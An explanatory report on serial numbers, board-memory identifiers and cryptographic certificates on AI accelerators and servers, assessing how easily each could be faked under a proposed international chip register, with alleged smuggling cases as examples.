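# Unique Identifiers on AI Accelerators and Servers, and How Hard They Are to Fake

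## What a chip-by-chip record needs from an identifier

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running artificial intelligence models, together with the module or card that carries it. The H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) from the American company NVIDIA, is a well-documented example. Such an accelerator leaves the factory with several identifiers: a serial number on a label, usually a serial number in a small memory on the board, a number burned into the silicon and, on newer products, a cryptographic certificate that lets the chip prove its identity. The server around it carries many more. Manufacturers add these identifiers for ordinary purposes such as warranty claims, repairs and the security of cloud customers' data.

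Researchers who study AI regulation have proposed another use for these identifiers. A government or an international body could keep a register of individual chips or servers, listing their identifiers, owners and locations, and send inspectors to check it against the machines. How much anyone could trust the register depends on how hard the identifiers are to fake.

### Proposals for a register

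*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, calls in Article V for a register that gives the location, type and quantity of AI chips and their "serial or other unique identifiers where available". The phrase "where available" would seem to let a party declare only a count for chips whose identifiers it could not supply. The draft targets groups of linked chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s. Two eight-GPU H100 servers only equal that limit, so it takes a third in the same building to exceed it.

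Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a proposed "Secure Chips Agreement". Its first phase would create unique IDs for state-of-the-art chips and a registry to which producers, sellers and resellers would report transfers. The ID could be digital, or the manufacturer could add it physically during production. The next phase would add chain-of-custody rules and random audits, and mandatory security features on the chip itself would follow.

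*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes the inspections in the most detail. Baker presents the scheme to show that methods with nuclear precedents could work, not as a policy recommendation. States in this hypothetical agreement must ensure that every cutting-edge AI chip on their territory has certain design features, including a unique identifier. They must also report each chip's existence, location, specifications and identifier to an international organization, and keep the report current. Inspectors then pick a random sample of the identifiers declared at a site, ask the operator for those chips and check that they are there, which exposes chips that have left. They also count the chips in a server room and read the identifiers of some of them, which exposes chips missing from the report.

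A few treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia used serial numbers to detect the diversion of missiles, Baker notes, and the International Atomic Energy Agency uses them to track fuel rod assemblies. The agency uses more sophisticated identifiers for its tamper-indicating seals, because a cheat would want to replace those with counterfeits. The missile precedent carries over to chips only in part, since a convincing dummy is presumably harder to build for a missile than for a circuit board.

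Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give several reasons to list chips even though data centers are large and visible: advances in distributed training will let many data centers act as one, covert data centers may be difficult to find, and chips are closer to the activity that an agreement would regulate. The chip supply chain is also narrow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that as of 2023 fewer than two dozen facilities made chips at the more advanced process sizes, below 14 nanometers. Ansari rates a chip registry running from fabrication to destruction as "near-term", meaning that it needs engineering but no fundamental research. Data-center inspections would still depend on access granted by the inspected country, according to Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) in *Verification methods for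 international AI agreements*.

A register could in principle record only totals. Scher and Thiergart observe that inspectors could start immediately by counting chips and setting up cameras. But counting 10,000 chips does not establish that they are the 10,000 the owner declared. The owner could truck the same chips from one site to the next ahead of the inspectors, or replace H100s it had sold with cheaper cards. Inspectors can detect both by checking identifiers, provided that the owner cannot fake them.

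The arithmetic of sampling gives a sense of how much hangs on that proviso. Suppose that an owner has replaced a fraction $f$ of the chips at a large site with substitutes, and that checking one substitute exposes it with probability $d$. Then $n$ random checks expose at least one substitute with probability

$$1-(1-fd)^n.$$

If 5% of the chips have been replaced and nobody can fake the identifiers ($d=1$), 59 checks give a 95% chance of detecting a substitute. If the fakes are good enough that a check of a substitute exposes it only one time in ten, the same chance takes about 600 checks. If the fakes are perfect, even checking every chip in the building will not expose a substitute.

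### What is inside a server

The die, the piece of silicon that does the computing, is the part that matters to a register, and it sits inside several layers of hardware. In an H100 it shares a package with stacks of memory, and some other accelerators have more than one die. The package sits on a module, the unit a technician replaces. Some modules are cards for a standard PCIe slot. In larger servers they are flat boards that plug into a baseboard, which connects several accelerators to one another. The baseboard lies in a tray that slides into a chassis (the metal box people usually call a server), and several chassis fill a rack.

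The example machine is the DGX H100, NVIDIA's own eight-GPU server. According to NVIDIA's introduction to the system, the chassis is 14 inches high, weighs up to 130 kilograms, and has a GPU tray and a separate motherboard tray. The table lists the main parts with the identifiers that parts of each type normally carry.

| Part | Number in the machine | Identifiers on each |
|---|---|---|
| Chassis | 1 | System serial number |
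| Motherboard | 1 | Board serial number |
| GPU baseboard | 1 | Board serial number |
| H100 module | 8 | Board serial number, GPU UUID, PDI, die ID, device certificate |
| Main processor | 2 | Serial number |
| Network adapter | 10 | Serial number, plus an address for each port |
| Memory module | 32 | Serial number |
| Drive | 10 | Serial number |
| Power supply | 6 | Serial number |

At one serial number per part, that makes roughly 70 serial numbers. Each H100 also has four other identifiers: the GPU UUID, a long identifier that NVIDIA's driver reports; the Per Device Identifier (PDI), a 64-bit number that NVIDIA's software reports as unique to each GPU; the die ID, a number written into the silicon at manufacture; and the device certificate. These bring the total to about 100, not counting network addresses.

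The server has other components too. One is the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that reports on and controls the hardware. NVIDIA's *Viewing the Installed Firmware and Package Versions* shows a sample query that returns the system's serial number and 66 firmware entries. The entries list software versions rather than identifiers, and some parts have more than one. Each GPU, for example, has separate entries for its main firmware, a configuration memory and a companion security chip. Still, the list gives an idea of how much hardware a single number would represent if a register recorded only the one on the chassis.

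That hardware can also change. Dell's service instructions for an eight-GPU server describe how to pull out the GPU tray and replace one failed H100. The motherboard tray of the DGX H100 also comes out, and NVIDIA's *Motherboard Tray* instructions cover adding and replacing memory modules. After a few years of ordinary repairs, a chassis with its original serial number may hold several accelerators that were not there when the owner declared it.

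Rack-sized systems such as NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, which joins 72 GPUs in one rack, add a layer of nesting. Software on these systems can report where each GPU sits. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* lists fields that include the serial number of the GPU's chassis, its slot, its tray, the node within the slot and the module within the node. The switches that connect the GPUs have their own serial numbers, which NVIDIA documents in the manual for the switches' operating system. An inspector could use these records to reconstruct the nesting, so long as the software returned true values.

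### Naming a device and proving it

Identification means stating which device this is, and authentication means providing evidence that the statement is true. Most numbers on a server only identify a device, as a passport number identifies a traveler. The passport's photograph and security printing help a border guard authenticate the traveler's claim.

Some identifiers can change when a GPU is moved. The command-line tool supplied with NVIDIA's driver lets an operator select a GPU by its board serial number, its UUID, its PCI bus ID or its place in the driver's numbering. The last two depend on where the GPU is installed. If a technician swaps two modules, the serial numbers move with the modules but the bus IDs stay with the slots, so a register built on bus IDs would track slots rather than modules.

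There are three ways to fake a device's identity: altering its identifier, copying its identifier onto another device, and borrowing, in which a genuine device answers for another. Suppose an owner has declared 1,000 H100s and secretly sold 100 of them abroad. The buyer might alter the identifiers of the smuggled chips so that nobody who found them could trace them to the seller. The seller might copy the missing identifiers onto 100 cheaper cards or dummies. Or, if the inspector sends questions over a network, the seller might route them to the sold chips, and the inspector would receive authentic answers from another country and wrongly conclude that the owner still has the chips.

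### Keys, signatures, certificates and fuses

Cryptography can supply the authentication that a plain number lacks. The basic tool is a pair of linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The holder keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature on a message. The signature is a number that depends on both the message and the key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. The method is secure only while nobody can steal the private key or work it out from the public one.

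In an accelerator, the private key is the device identity key, a secret unique to one chip and meant never to leave it. A verifier sends the chip a nonce, a fresh random number, and the chip returns it in a signed answer. The nonce prevents an owner from replaying a recorded answer after selling the chip. Engineers call the signed answer an attestation, and it normally also reports the state of the chip's firmware.

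A valid signature shows only that the answer came from whoever holds a certain private key. An owner could generate a key pair on a laptop and present the public key as an H100's. To prevent this, the manufacturer signs a device certificate stating that a given public key belongs to a genuine chip it made. A verifier who knows the manufacturer's own public key can check the certificate without contacting anyone, but must trust the manufacturer to sign only for real chips and to guard its signing key.

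The secrets and numbers inside the chip must be stored where the owner cannot rewrite them. Chipmakers use eFuses, which are one-time-programmable bits on the die. A fuse starts in one state, say 0, and once the manufacturer sets it to 1, it can never return to 0. Four fuses reading 0101 could therefore still become 0111 but never 0001, so a careful design also locks the unused fuses or adds check bits that expose a later change. Ansari reports that the H100's security functions rely on keys that NVIDIA fuses into the GPU at manufacture.

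Identifiers differ in the kind of fakery they have to withstand. A label, or a number in rewritable memory, can be both altered and copied. Storing a number in fuses mostly prevents altering but does much less to prevent copying, because an inspector normally reads the number through software, and software on a substitute can return any number its owner likes. A certificate is public and useless without its key, so it is the key that has to resist copying. Scher and Thiergart treat protecting the key as the main security issue for chips that report their own location, because an adversary who extracted it could spoof the chip's location.

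Borrowing is harder to rule out with cryptography alone, because a relayed answer comes from a genuine chip and so has a valid signature. The inspector also needs something besides the signature, such as a physical seal or a tight time limit on the reply, to connect the answer to the box being inspected.

### Five tests for an identifier

An ideal identifier for a register would pass five tests:

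1. It is unique, so that no two devices share it.
2. It is permanent, and survives repair, resale and software updates.
3. An inspector can read it without the owner's goodwill.
4. It is hard to copy onto another device.
5. It belongs to the part that does the computing.

Uniqueness is the easiest of these to achieve, but a serial number is unique only among one manufacturer's products, so a register has to record the manufacturer as well. Permanence depends mostly on where the number is stored. An owner can peel off a label or overwrite a memory but cannot reset a fuse.

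The third test is stricter than it looks. In *How to Locate the Serial Number of an NVIDIA GPU*, NVIDIA (2023) describes a sticker with a bar code, a query through the driver and a query through the BMC, and warns that some BMCs cannot list a GPU's serial number. Both queries pass through a computer that the owner controls. Reading the sticker avoids that computer, but it requires a visit and probably opening the chassis. A signed answer has an advantage here because the owner can block it but cannot change it unnoticed. If an owner who has promised to answer goes silent, the inspector has a reason to visit.

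Baker describes unique identifiers as features that are hard to counterfeit quickly, and the word "quickly" makes the standard attainable. If inspectors arrive at short notice and choose their sample on the spot, a forgery that takes a week per chip may be no use to the owner. The right identifier also depends on who is cheating, which could be a smuggler with a label printer or a national laboratory with an electron microscope. Ansari separates commercial actors, well-resourced non-state groups and nation-states, and argues for hardware on which tampering leaves evidence rather than hardware that nobody can tamper with. Scher and Thiergart assume the hardest case, a state with ample resources and physical possession of the chips.

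The fifth test concerns which part the number identifies. A chassis serial number identifies only the chassis, and a network adapter's identifies only the adapter. NVIDIA shows one of its BlueField-3 cards reporting a serial number from its own memory, which would be the same whichever accelerator was beside it, or if there were none. Even an accelerator's board serial number identifies the module and not the die. For a register of computing capacity, the die is the part to track, because an owner who moves it to another board has moved the accelerator, regardless of the label on the old board.

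## Serial numbers printed on labels

An inspector who reads a serial number from a label does not rely on the owner's software, but still has to assume that the label belongs to the hardware it is on. In a case that American prosecutors announced in March 2026, the labels were allegedly on replicas that could not compute anything.

### Who assigns the numbers and what they encode

On an NVIDIA card for a PCIe slot, the serial number sticker is on the rear plate, near the metal bracket that fixes the card to the chassis. Every other model also has a sticker, but its position varies. The A800 and H800, which NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market under earlier export rules, carry the same kind of label.

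NVIDIA's guide does not explain the digits, but its six sample numbers all have 13 digits and may include a production date. In 1565019031035, the fourth and fifth digits (50) could be a week and the next two (19) a year, which would date the card to December 2019. The other samples have 02, 17, 26 and 45 in the week position and years from 2019 to 2022. One of them, from an H100, would date to the end of June 2022, and it appears in a software log from that August. Another would date a baseboard to April 2019, but the record containing it gives a production date of April 2021. The guide also prints that number for a GPU module, so it is probably a placeholder. Six samples are weak evidence, but a factory code, a week, a year and a running count would be an ordinary way to number a product.

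If that reading is right, anyone can make up a serial number that looks genuine. An inspector could catch an invented number by checking it against NVIDIA's list of issued numbers, but this would not catch a number copied from a real card.

A label may also carry a part number, such as 900-21228-3850-100 for one GPU board in NVIDIA's guide. All boards of the same product and version share a part number. A register would need both numbers, because the part number indicates how capable the chip should be and the serial number identifies the individual unit.

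The company that assembles the server assigns the number on the chassis. Dell calls this number a service tag, a code of seven letters and digits, and prints a longer "express service code" with it. The two codes are the same value written in base 36 and in base 10, so recording both only helps catch typing errors. Huawei's server numbers are longer and include a product code and the year and month of manufacture. AMD gives its Instinct accelerators board serial numbers, as NVIDIA does with its own accelerators. These numbering systems are independent, so nobody can work out from a Dell service tag which NVIDIA modules are in the chassis unless Dell recorded them when it built the machine.

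The chip package has its own marks, which the chipmaker usually applies with a laser. Intel marks the metal lid of a server processor with a batch number and a serial number. The marks on a GPU typically give the model, a date code and a production lot. A lot can include many chips, so a lot code can show that a chip is older than its owner claims but cannot identify the individual chip. The marks lie under the heat sink, so an inspector can read them only by taking the module out of service, removing the heat sink and cleaning off the heat-conducting material. Few owners would accept that for more than a handful of chips.

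### A label identifies the surface under it

On the cards in NVIDIA's guide, the serial number sticker is on the rear plate. A technician could unscrew and swap the plates of two such cards, and the printed serial numbers with them, without changing either board. Likewise, the hardware inside a labeled chassis or shipping box can be replaced without changing the label. A printed serial number is a good guide to the hardware only while nobody has a reason to separate the hardware from the labeled part.

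Serial numbers appear on several surfaces, and different people see different ones. Customs officers and warehouse staff mostly see the box, while an auditor walking along a row of racks sees the fronts of the chassis. The label on a module is visible only when someone opens the machine, and almost nobody sees the mark on the chip package. A cheat therefore needs to falsify only the serial number on the surface that the expected inspector will look at.

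The materials differ too. The costs in this table are rough orders of magnitude.

| Mark | Removing it | Trace of removal | Making a duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sticker | Minutes, with household tools | Often none | A label printer, at a few hundred dollars |
| Tamper-evident label | Slower, with a real chance of failure | Torn film, or a pattern left on the surface | Harder if the label has a hologram or random features |
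| Laser mark | Grinding or resurfacing | Damage that a trained eye can usually find | A marking laser, at a few thousand dollars |

Tamper-evident labels either fall apart when somebody peels them or leave a pattern behind, often the word "VOID". This makes it harder to move a genuine label to another machine, but it does much less to stop a cheat who leaves the genuine label in place and prints a second one for the substitute. The inspector also has to know what an intact label looks like and examine each one closely, which is hard to keep up through a row of 500 servers.

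Laser marks protect well against alteration but, like printed labels, poorly against copying. Removing a mark from a genuine chip takes work and usually leaves a scar. But a forger can engrave any number on the blank metal lid of a dummy chip, where there is no earlier mark to reveal the forgery. Copying a laser mark costs perhaps ten times as much as copying a sticker, but the money goes on one machine that can then mark thousands of parts.

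Arms-control engineers have addressed copying with labels that not even their maker can reproduce. Sandia National Laboratories developed a tag made of clear resin with reflective particles scattered randomly through it. An inspector photographs the pattern when applying the tag and checks the tag against the photograph on the next visit. Such a tag would be much better than a serial number sticker for accelerators, but somebody trustworthy would have to attach it to each module, ideally in the factory. The tag would identify only the surface it is attached to, so it would have to bridge the package and the board so that nobody could separate them without breaking it.

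### The dummy servers

The best-documented failure of labels is a criminal case in New York. The main public account is the U.S. Department of Justice's press release *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, which announces an indictment that a Manhattan court unsealed on March 19, 2026. The indictment charges Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun with conspiring to send servers with restricted NVIDIA chips to China. The release does not name the server manufacturer, but *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* (Gerut, 2026) identifies it as Supermicro, a Californian company that Liaw helped found. Chang ran its Taiwan office, and Sun was an outside broker. Supermicro is not a defendant and says the alleged conduct violated its policies.

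Prosecutors allege that the three used a company in Southeast Asia, "Company-1" in the indictment, as a false end customer. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Supermicro assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them through its facilities in Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly took this route between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

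Purchases on that scale attracted attention inside Supermicro, and the compliance team put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it appear that Company-1 had enough data-center space for everything it was buying. The servers were gone by then. The Justice Department alleges that the defendants replaced them with thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working physical replicas, at the sites where Company-1 claimed to be storing its purchases. At an audit in August 2025, the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

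The U.S. Department of Commerce, which administers the export rules, then arranged its own inspection for December. Some of the dummy servers from August were allegedly used again. Before the inspectors came, Sun and another broker unpacked them, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial number stickers on both the servers and their boxes, and repacked them in the manufacturer's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the work, and the Justice Department published stills from the footage. EconoTimes dates the recording to December 18, the day before the inspection, and also reports an allegation that Sun answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

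The U.S. Department of Justice does not specify where the stickers came from. They might have been genuine labels that somebody kept when the real servers left for China, or printed copies. The brokers might also have been giving old dummies new numbers. If the replicas had stood in for one batch of servers in August, they would have needed different stickers to stand in for another in December. An inspector reading the labels would have seen the same thing in all three cases. A tamper-evident label would have obstructed only moving genuine labels to the dummies.

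By early December 2026 the case had produced one guilty plea and no trial. Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, as Freifeld (2026) reported in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) lists the four counts: conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. His plea agreement requires him to provide information and testify if prosecutors ask, and the court is due to sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and has a court date in May 2027. Chang is still at large in Taiwan.

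Sun's guilt on those four counts is therefore settled, but a plea to a conspiracy does not by itself establish every detail in an indictment. The account of the stickers remains an allegation, though video supports it. Nothing has been proved against Liaw or Chang. For the design of a register, who did it matters less than whether it could be done, and a small company could buy everything the alleged method required.

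Baker suspects that a dummy circuit board is easier to build than a dummy missile, which may understate how easy the hardware is to fake. The alleged replicas did not need convincing circuit boards, because they only had to pass a visual check of the outside of a server in a box.

### Checks that would have exposed the replicas

Switching on a dummy server would have exposed it, because a non-working replica cannot start up, list its GPUs or run a calculation. If the owner says that unit is faulty, the inspector can ask for the next one. By the sampling formula for inspections, if half of the 2,107 servers had been dummies, switching on five at random would have had a 97% chance of finding at least one. If all of them had been dummies, switching on one would have been enough. Reading all 2,107 labels would have found none of the dummies if each had a perfect fake label.

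Opening the machines would also have worked, though less reliably. An inspector who pulled out a GPU tray could see whether it held accelerator modules. But a better-prepared owner could, at some expense, fill the trays with broken or obsolete cards. The inspector would then need to know what the right modules look like.

Other checks don't require access to the inside of the server. An eight-GPU H100 machine draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so 2,107 of them in use would need roughly 21 megawatts. A company that had installed them would have the electricity bills. If it had kept them boxed in a warehouse, it would have to explain why it bought such sought-after hardware and left it idle. A delayed building could be the reason, and an inspector could check the company's lease by asking the landlord, which is easier than checking whether a label is false.

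An unannounced inspection would have helped less than one might expect, because an owner who already has the replicas and stickers in the building may need only hours to prepare. The preparation on camera allegedly took place the day before the inspection. Baker's standard for an identifier is that nobody can counterfeit it quickly.

A power-on test exposes a crude replica, but a cheaper working server that reported false serial numbers could pass it. The test therefore shifts the forgery from the label to the memory and the silicon, where it at least costs more.

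### Removing a label to hide the goods

The dummy servers needed labels, but smugglers are better off shipping goods without them, as with the unmarked boxes in the Supermicro indictment. EconoTimes describes another case, in which Houston prosecutors allege that goods were stripped of their NVIDIA markings at a warehouse in the United States and relabeled "SANDKYAN", a nonexistent brand. A customs officer with a list of wanted NVIDIA serial numbers would have had nothing on the goods to check against it.

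Replacing a label is altering rather than copying, and it is easier because the forger does not need to match anything. It also protects the smuggler for a shorter time. It defeats a border check that looks at boxes, but a laboratory examining seized goods can check other identifiers. Somebody who ran the hardware from one of the Houston boxes, for example, could presumably still have found NVIDIA's serial number in the board's memory, unless the warehouse had changed that as well.

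Some diversions need no relabeling. In a Los Angeles case in the same survey, documents that appeared valid listed the shipments' destination as Malaysia or Singapore, which did not require licenses at the time. In Taiwan, prosecutors in Keelung allege that 74 servers out of a group of 130 with NVIDIA's B300 chips entered China. Even simple serial numbers would help there, because a list of them would show which 74 servers were missing, not just how many, and investigators could recognize those servers if they turned up.

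### The rack in Shanghai

In November 2026, Bloomberg used Chinese loan documents to report that a Shanghai data center had installed servers with NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which require an American license to ship to China. According to The Business Times' version of the report, *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a firm called Shanghai Shuoyao had offered a server rack as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan, about $14 million. A serial number in the filings identified the rack as a GB300 NVL72, a two-meter-tall cabinet that holds 72 accelerators and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. A second firm had described a GB200 server at the same site when it borrowed 90 million yuan.

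Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built the system, looked up the serial numbers in its own records. On November 30 it announced that they matched equipment it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). The company did not name the customer and said it did not know how the equipment had reached Shanghai. It had shipped the racks under an export license, according to EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026).

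A serial number made the tracing possible by narrowing the description "GB300 NVL72", which fits every rack of that model, to one sale. The number belonged to a whole rack, so one lookup covered 72 accelerators.

The number came from paperwork, however, and no inspector is reported to have read it off the machine. The match is still fairly strong evidence, since an invented number would be unlikely to coincide with a real Gigabyte shipment of the same product. A copied number is harder to rule out, because a borrower could in principle take one from somebody else's invoice and pledge a rack it had never owned. Gigabyte responded that the equipment should not have ended up in Shanghai, which suggests it took the report seriously. Even a genuine number would identify only the rack, not the 72 accelerators in it.

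The tracing also came late, because the rack was discovered about a year after it shipped. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) makes the general point that serial numbers often help only after the fact. Gigabyte's records also end with its own customer, so they could not show who moved the rack from Malaysia to China. The registry in Belfield's account, to which resellers would also report transfers, would fill part of that gap, at least for reported sales.

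The borrower in Shanghai presumably gave the true number because a bank wants to be able to identify its collateral. Owners often have similar reasons to report serial numbers honestly. They have to supply the number on a failed part to get it repaired under warranty, and if they insure their servers, they want the policy to cover the right ones. Some of these reasons don't apply to owners of diverted hardware. An NVIDIA spokesperson told Gerut that the company gives no service or support to such systems, so a smuggler gains nothing by reporting a fault.

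A register based on labels would therefore be accurate for owners who benefit from accurate records, and would help investigators once they had the hardware or a document describing it. A matching label is very weak evidence when the owner expects an inspection and has something to hide, because the owner may have prepared the label more carefully than any other part of the server.

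## Serial numbers stored in board memory and reported by software

The serial number on an accelerator's label is usually also stored in a memory chip on the board. An inspector can query it over a network without opening the chassis, and a short script can collect 10,000 numbers faster than a person can read a hundred labels. But the inspector no longer looks at the hardware, only at text that has passed through several programs the owner controls.

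### Where the numbers are stored

NVIDIA's data-center GPUs have an InfoROM, which NVIDIA describes as a small, persistent store of configuration and state data. NVIDIA's *Device Queries*, the manual for the driver's programming library, limits the serial number query to products with an InfoROM, which implies that the number is stored there. NVIDIA or a contract manufacturer writes the number at the factory.

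The InfoROM is writable, despite its name. It also holds counts of memory errors and a "black box" record, which change throughout the GPU's life. NVIDIA's management tool, nvidia-smi, can change several settings but has no command for changing the serial number. It also reports whether the InfoROM's checksum is valid. A checksum is a short value computed from stored data to catch accidental corruption. Unlike a signature, it can be computed without a secret. The driver library offers another checksum, which covers only the power and error-correction settings. NVIDIA suggests using it to confirm that two GPUs have the same configuration, so it cannot depend on the serial number.

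Baseboards, chassis and many cards have a FRU memory, a small rewritable chip named after the "field-replaceable unit" that it describes. The part's manufacturer fills it in, following a layout set out in Intel's *Platform Management FRU Information Storage Definition*. Source code from the Yocto Project, which makes tools for building Linux systems, lists the board fields in order. They start with the manufacturing date, manufacturer, product name, serial number and part number. The date is a three-byte count of minutes since the start of 1996, so it will run out in November 2027. The record ends with a checksum byte, chosen so that the bytes $b_1,\dots,b_n$ of the record satisfy

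$$b_1+b_2+\dots+b_n \equiv 0 \pmod{256}.$$

This detects a damaged byte but not a deliberate change. The H100 PCIe card also has a FRU memory, according to a copy of NVIDIA's product brief on Manuals+, so one card may store its serial number in two places.

A server's firmware holds a serial number and a UUID, a 16-byte identifier, for the server as a whole. Each time the server starts, the firmware builds a set of tables that describe the hardware to the operating system, in the standard format defined by DMTF's *System Management BIOS (SMBIOS) Reference Specification* (2024). Microsoft lists both identifiers among the fields of the "System Information" table. The firmware may get such data from elsewhere. For example, coreboot, an open-source firmware project, includes code that reads the chassis record from FRU memory through the BMC and reports an error if the checksum is wrong.

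Some manufacturers leave these fields at their default values. In the tables TekLager published for a small network appliance with firmware from 2025, the serial number is "Default string" and the UUID consists of zeros and the digits 2 to 9. Makers of AI servers are presumably more careful, but a register should reject such values because thousands of machines could share them.

Network cards have serial numbers and network addresses. According to NVIDIA's *Finding the GUID/MAC and Serial Number on the Adapter Card*, the label shows a MAC address for Ethernet or a GUID for InfiniBand, a kind of network common in AI clusters. Cards that support both kinds of network have both addresses, and the MAC address is derived from the GUID. The manufacturer assigns MAC addresses from blocks allocated to it by a standards body, so the first part of an address normally identifies the manufacturer. An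 operating system can use a different MAC address from the one stored on the card, in which case other machines on the local network see only the substitute. Phones do this routinely for privacy.

### Rewriting a number after a repair

A server's system board stores its serial number, so when a technician replaces the board, someone has to write the old number to the new one. Manufacturers provide tools for this. *Removal and Replacement Procedures*, an old HP server manual hosted by ManualsLib, shows the menu for this step. The menu includes a warning that users should not modify the serial number, that only qualified service staff should use the option, and that the value should always match the sticker. The excerpt shows no technical restriction that enforces the warning. HPE's newer instructions, *Replace the system board on a server that has a server profile*, note that an authorized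 service representative typically makes the change, but they also include a procedure for customers.

Dell is stricter. Its *PowerEdge* support article describes a backup copy of the service tag in flash memory outside the system board, usually in the server's front panel. When the firmware detects a new board, it offers to restore the tag from this copy. On two older generations of servers, a technician can type in the tag if the restore fails, but only while the field is empty, so a mistyped tag requires another new board. The automatic restore also covers Dell's XE9680, an eight-GPU AI server.

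One Lenovo tool can set the numbers only once, on an unused board. When that tool doesn't allow a change, another Lenovo tool can set the system serial number and UUID from Windows or Linux, or over the network with a BMC password. The memory therefore remains rewritable, and an owner with ordinary administrator access can apparently give such a server another server's serial number.

These tools have good uses. Lenovo, for example, links a server's licenses to its UUID, and a chassis number that nobody could rewrite would be lost the first time the board failed. But the tools also make these numbers less suitable for the register, which needs a number that survives repairs and that the owner cannot change.

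Accelerators mostly avoid this conflict. Technicians normally replace a failed H100 module as a whole, and the new module comes with its own numbers, so data-center staff have no reason to rewrite them. The module's serial number is therefore a better basis for a register than the chassis number, even if nobody tries to cheat. The register does have to record that one module has replaced another.

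### How unique and how permanent

In the manual for its management tool, NVIDIA calls the board serial number a "globally unique immutable alphanumeric value" that matches the number printed on the board. The same manual recommends other ways to select a GPU, because several GPUs on one board might share a serial number. For the same reason, NVIDIA has retired the library function that finds a GPU by its serial number, and the function returns an error on a board with two GPUs.

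The number is therefore unique to the board but not always to the GPU. For an H100 module, which has one GPU, the difference doesn't matter. In NVIDIA's GB200 systems, two GPUs share a board with a processor, so a register that counted distinct board serial numbers might count two GPUs as one. The GPU UUID and PDI are meant to distinguish individual GPUs.

Some cards report no serial number. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Nvidia gpu serial numbers*, a user checked published outputs and found that GeForce cards, NVIDIA's consumer line, always showed "N/A". The user pointed out that several companies make these cards, so NVIDIA would have to coordinate their numbering to keep serial numbers unique. The survey was informal, but its result is consistent with the fact that NVIDIA limits the serial number query to products with an InfoROM.

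The word "immutable" is more doubtful. It accurately describes normal use, since nvidia-smi has no command to change the serial number. But the InfoROM as a whole is rewritable, and NVIDIA's manuals for the tool and the library describe no signature on the serial number. Someone with physical access to the board and the right skills might be able to change it. NVIDIA may protect that part of the memory in ways it does not publicize, so it is hard for outsiders to estimate how difficult the change would be.

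### Reading through the operating system

The usual way to read an accelerator's serial number is through the driver:

1. An administrator runs nvidia-smi.
2. The tool calls a function in the driver's programming library.
3. The library passes the request to the driver, which runs inside the operating system.
4. The driver obtains the number from the GPU.
5. The number returns through the same layers, and the tool prints it.

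NVIDIA's example output gives the product name as "NVIDIA H100 PCIe", the architecture as "Hopper" and the serial number as 0002622210000. On Windows, a recent enough driver also shows the serial number in a graphical control panel.

All the software in this chain runs on the owner's computer, and no signature protects the number on its way to the screen. An owner who has replaced an H100 with a cheaper card can therefore still report the H100's serial number without rewriting any memory, by changing what the library returns or what the tool prints. A correct number in the InfoROM does not prevent this, because the inspector sees only the software's report.

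The product name in the same output is no more trustworthy than the serial number, but an inspector can test it. A cheaper card that reports itself as an H100 will be too slow on a demanding calculation or will run out of memory. The inspector can't test the serial number this way, because two H100s do the same work at nearly the same speed.

The chassis, slot and tray fields of rack-sized systems are available only on Blackwell and later GPUs. The slot number counts both switch and GPU trays, whereas the tray index counts only GPU trays, so the two can differ for the same GPU. The chassis number presumably comes from the rack's hardware, because a GPU can move to another rack. Administrators can also attach a hostname to a Blackwell GPU, which should not be registered as a factory identifier.

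An inspector could avoid relying on the owner's operating system by starting the server from the inspector's own drive. The reading would then depend on the server's firmware and the card, which are both harder to tamper with than a program. But the server would have to stop its work, and owners would worry about what else the inspector's software could read. A PCIe card could instead be moved to the inspector's own computer, which is even better. But an H100 module from an eight-GPU server needs a matching baseboard, which few inspectors could bring.

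### Reading through the BMC

The BMC offers a route that avoids the operating system. It has its own processor and keeps running when the main processors are off:

1. The BMC reads the FRU memories over a management bus, a slow connection that runs between the boards. It may also query the GPUs over this bus.
2. On NVIDIA's eight-GPU baseboards, a separate management controller gathers the GPU data and passes it to the BMC.
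3. The BMC adds the results to an inventory of the server.
4. A person reads the inventory in the BMC's web console, or a program fetches it through Redfish, a DMTF standard for managing servers with web requests.

Dell, HPE and Lenovo each have their own console and show GPU serial numbers in a different menu. Redfish gives programs a common format, though when NVIDIA wrote its guide in October 2023 the GPU query was still fairly new, and the company advised customers to check whether their hardware supported it. The guide's sample responses, for an eight-GPU baseboard and one of its GPUs, contain these entries:

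| Entry | Part number | Serial number |
|---|---|---|
| Baseboard: board | 699-24584-0000-400 | 0321719078904 |
| Baseboard: product | 935-22887-2500-000 | 0321719078904 |
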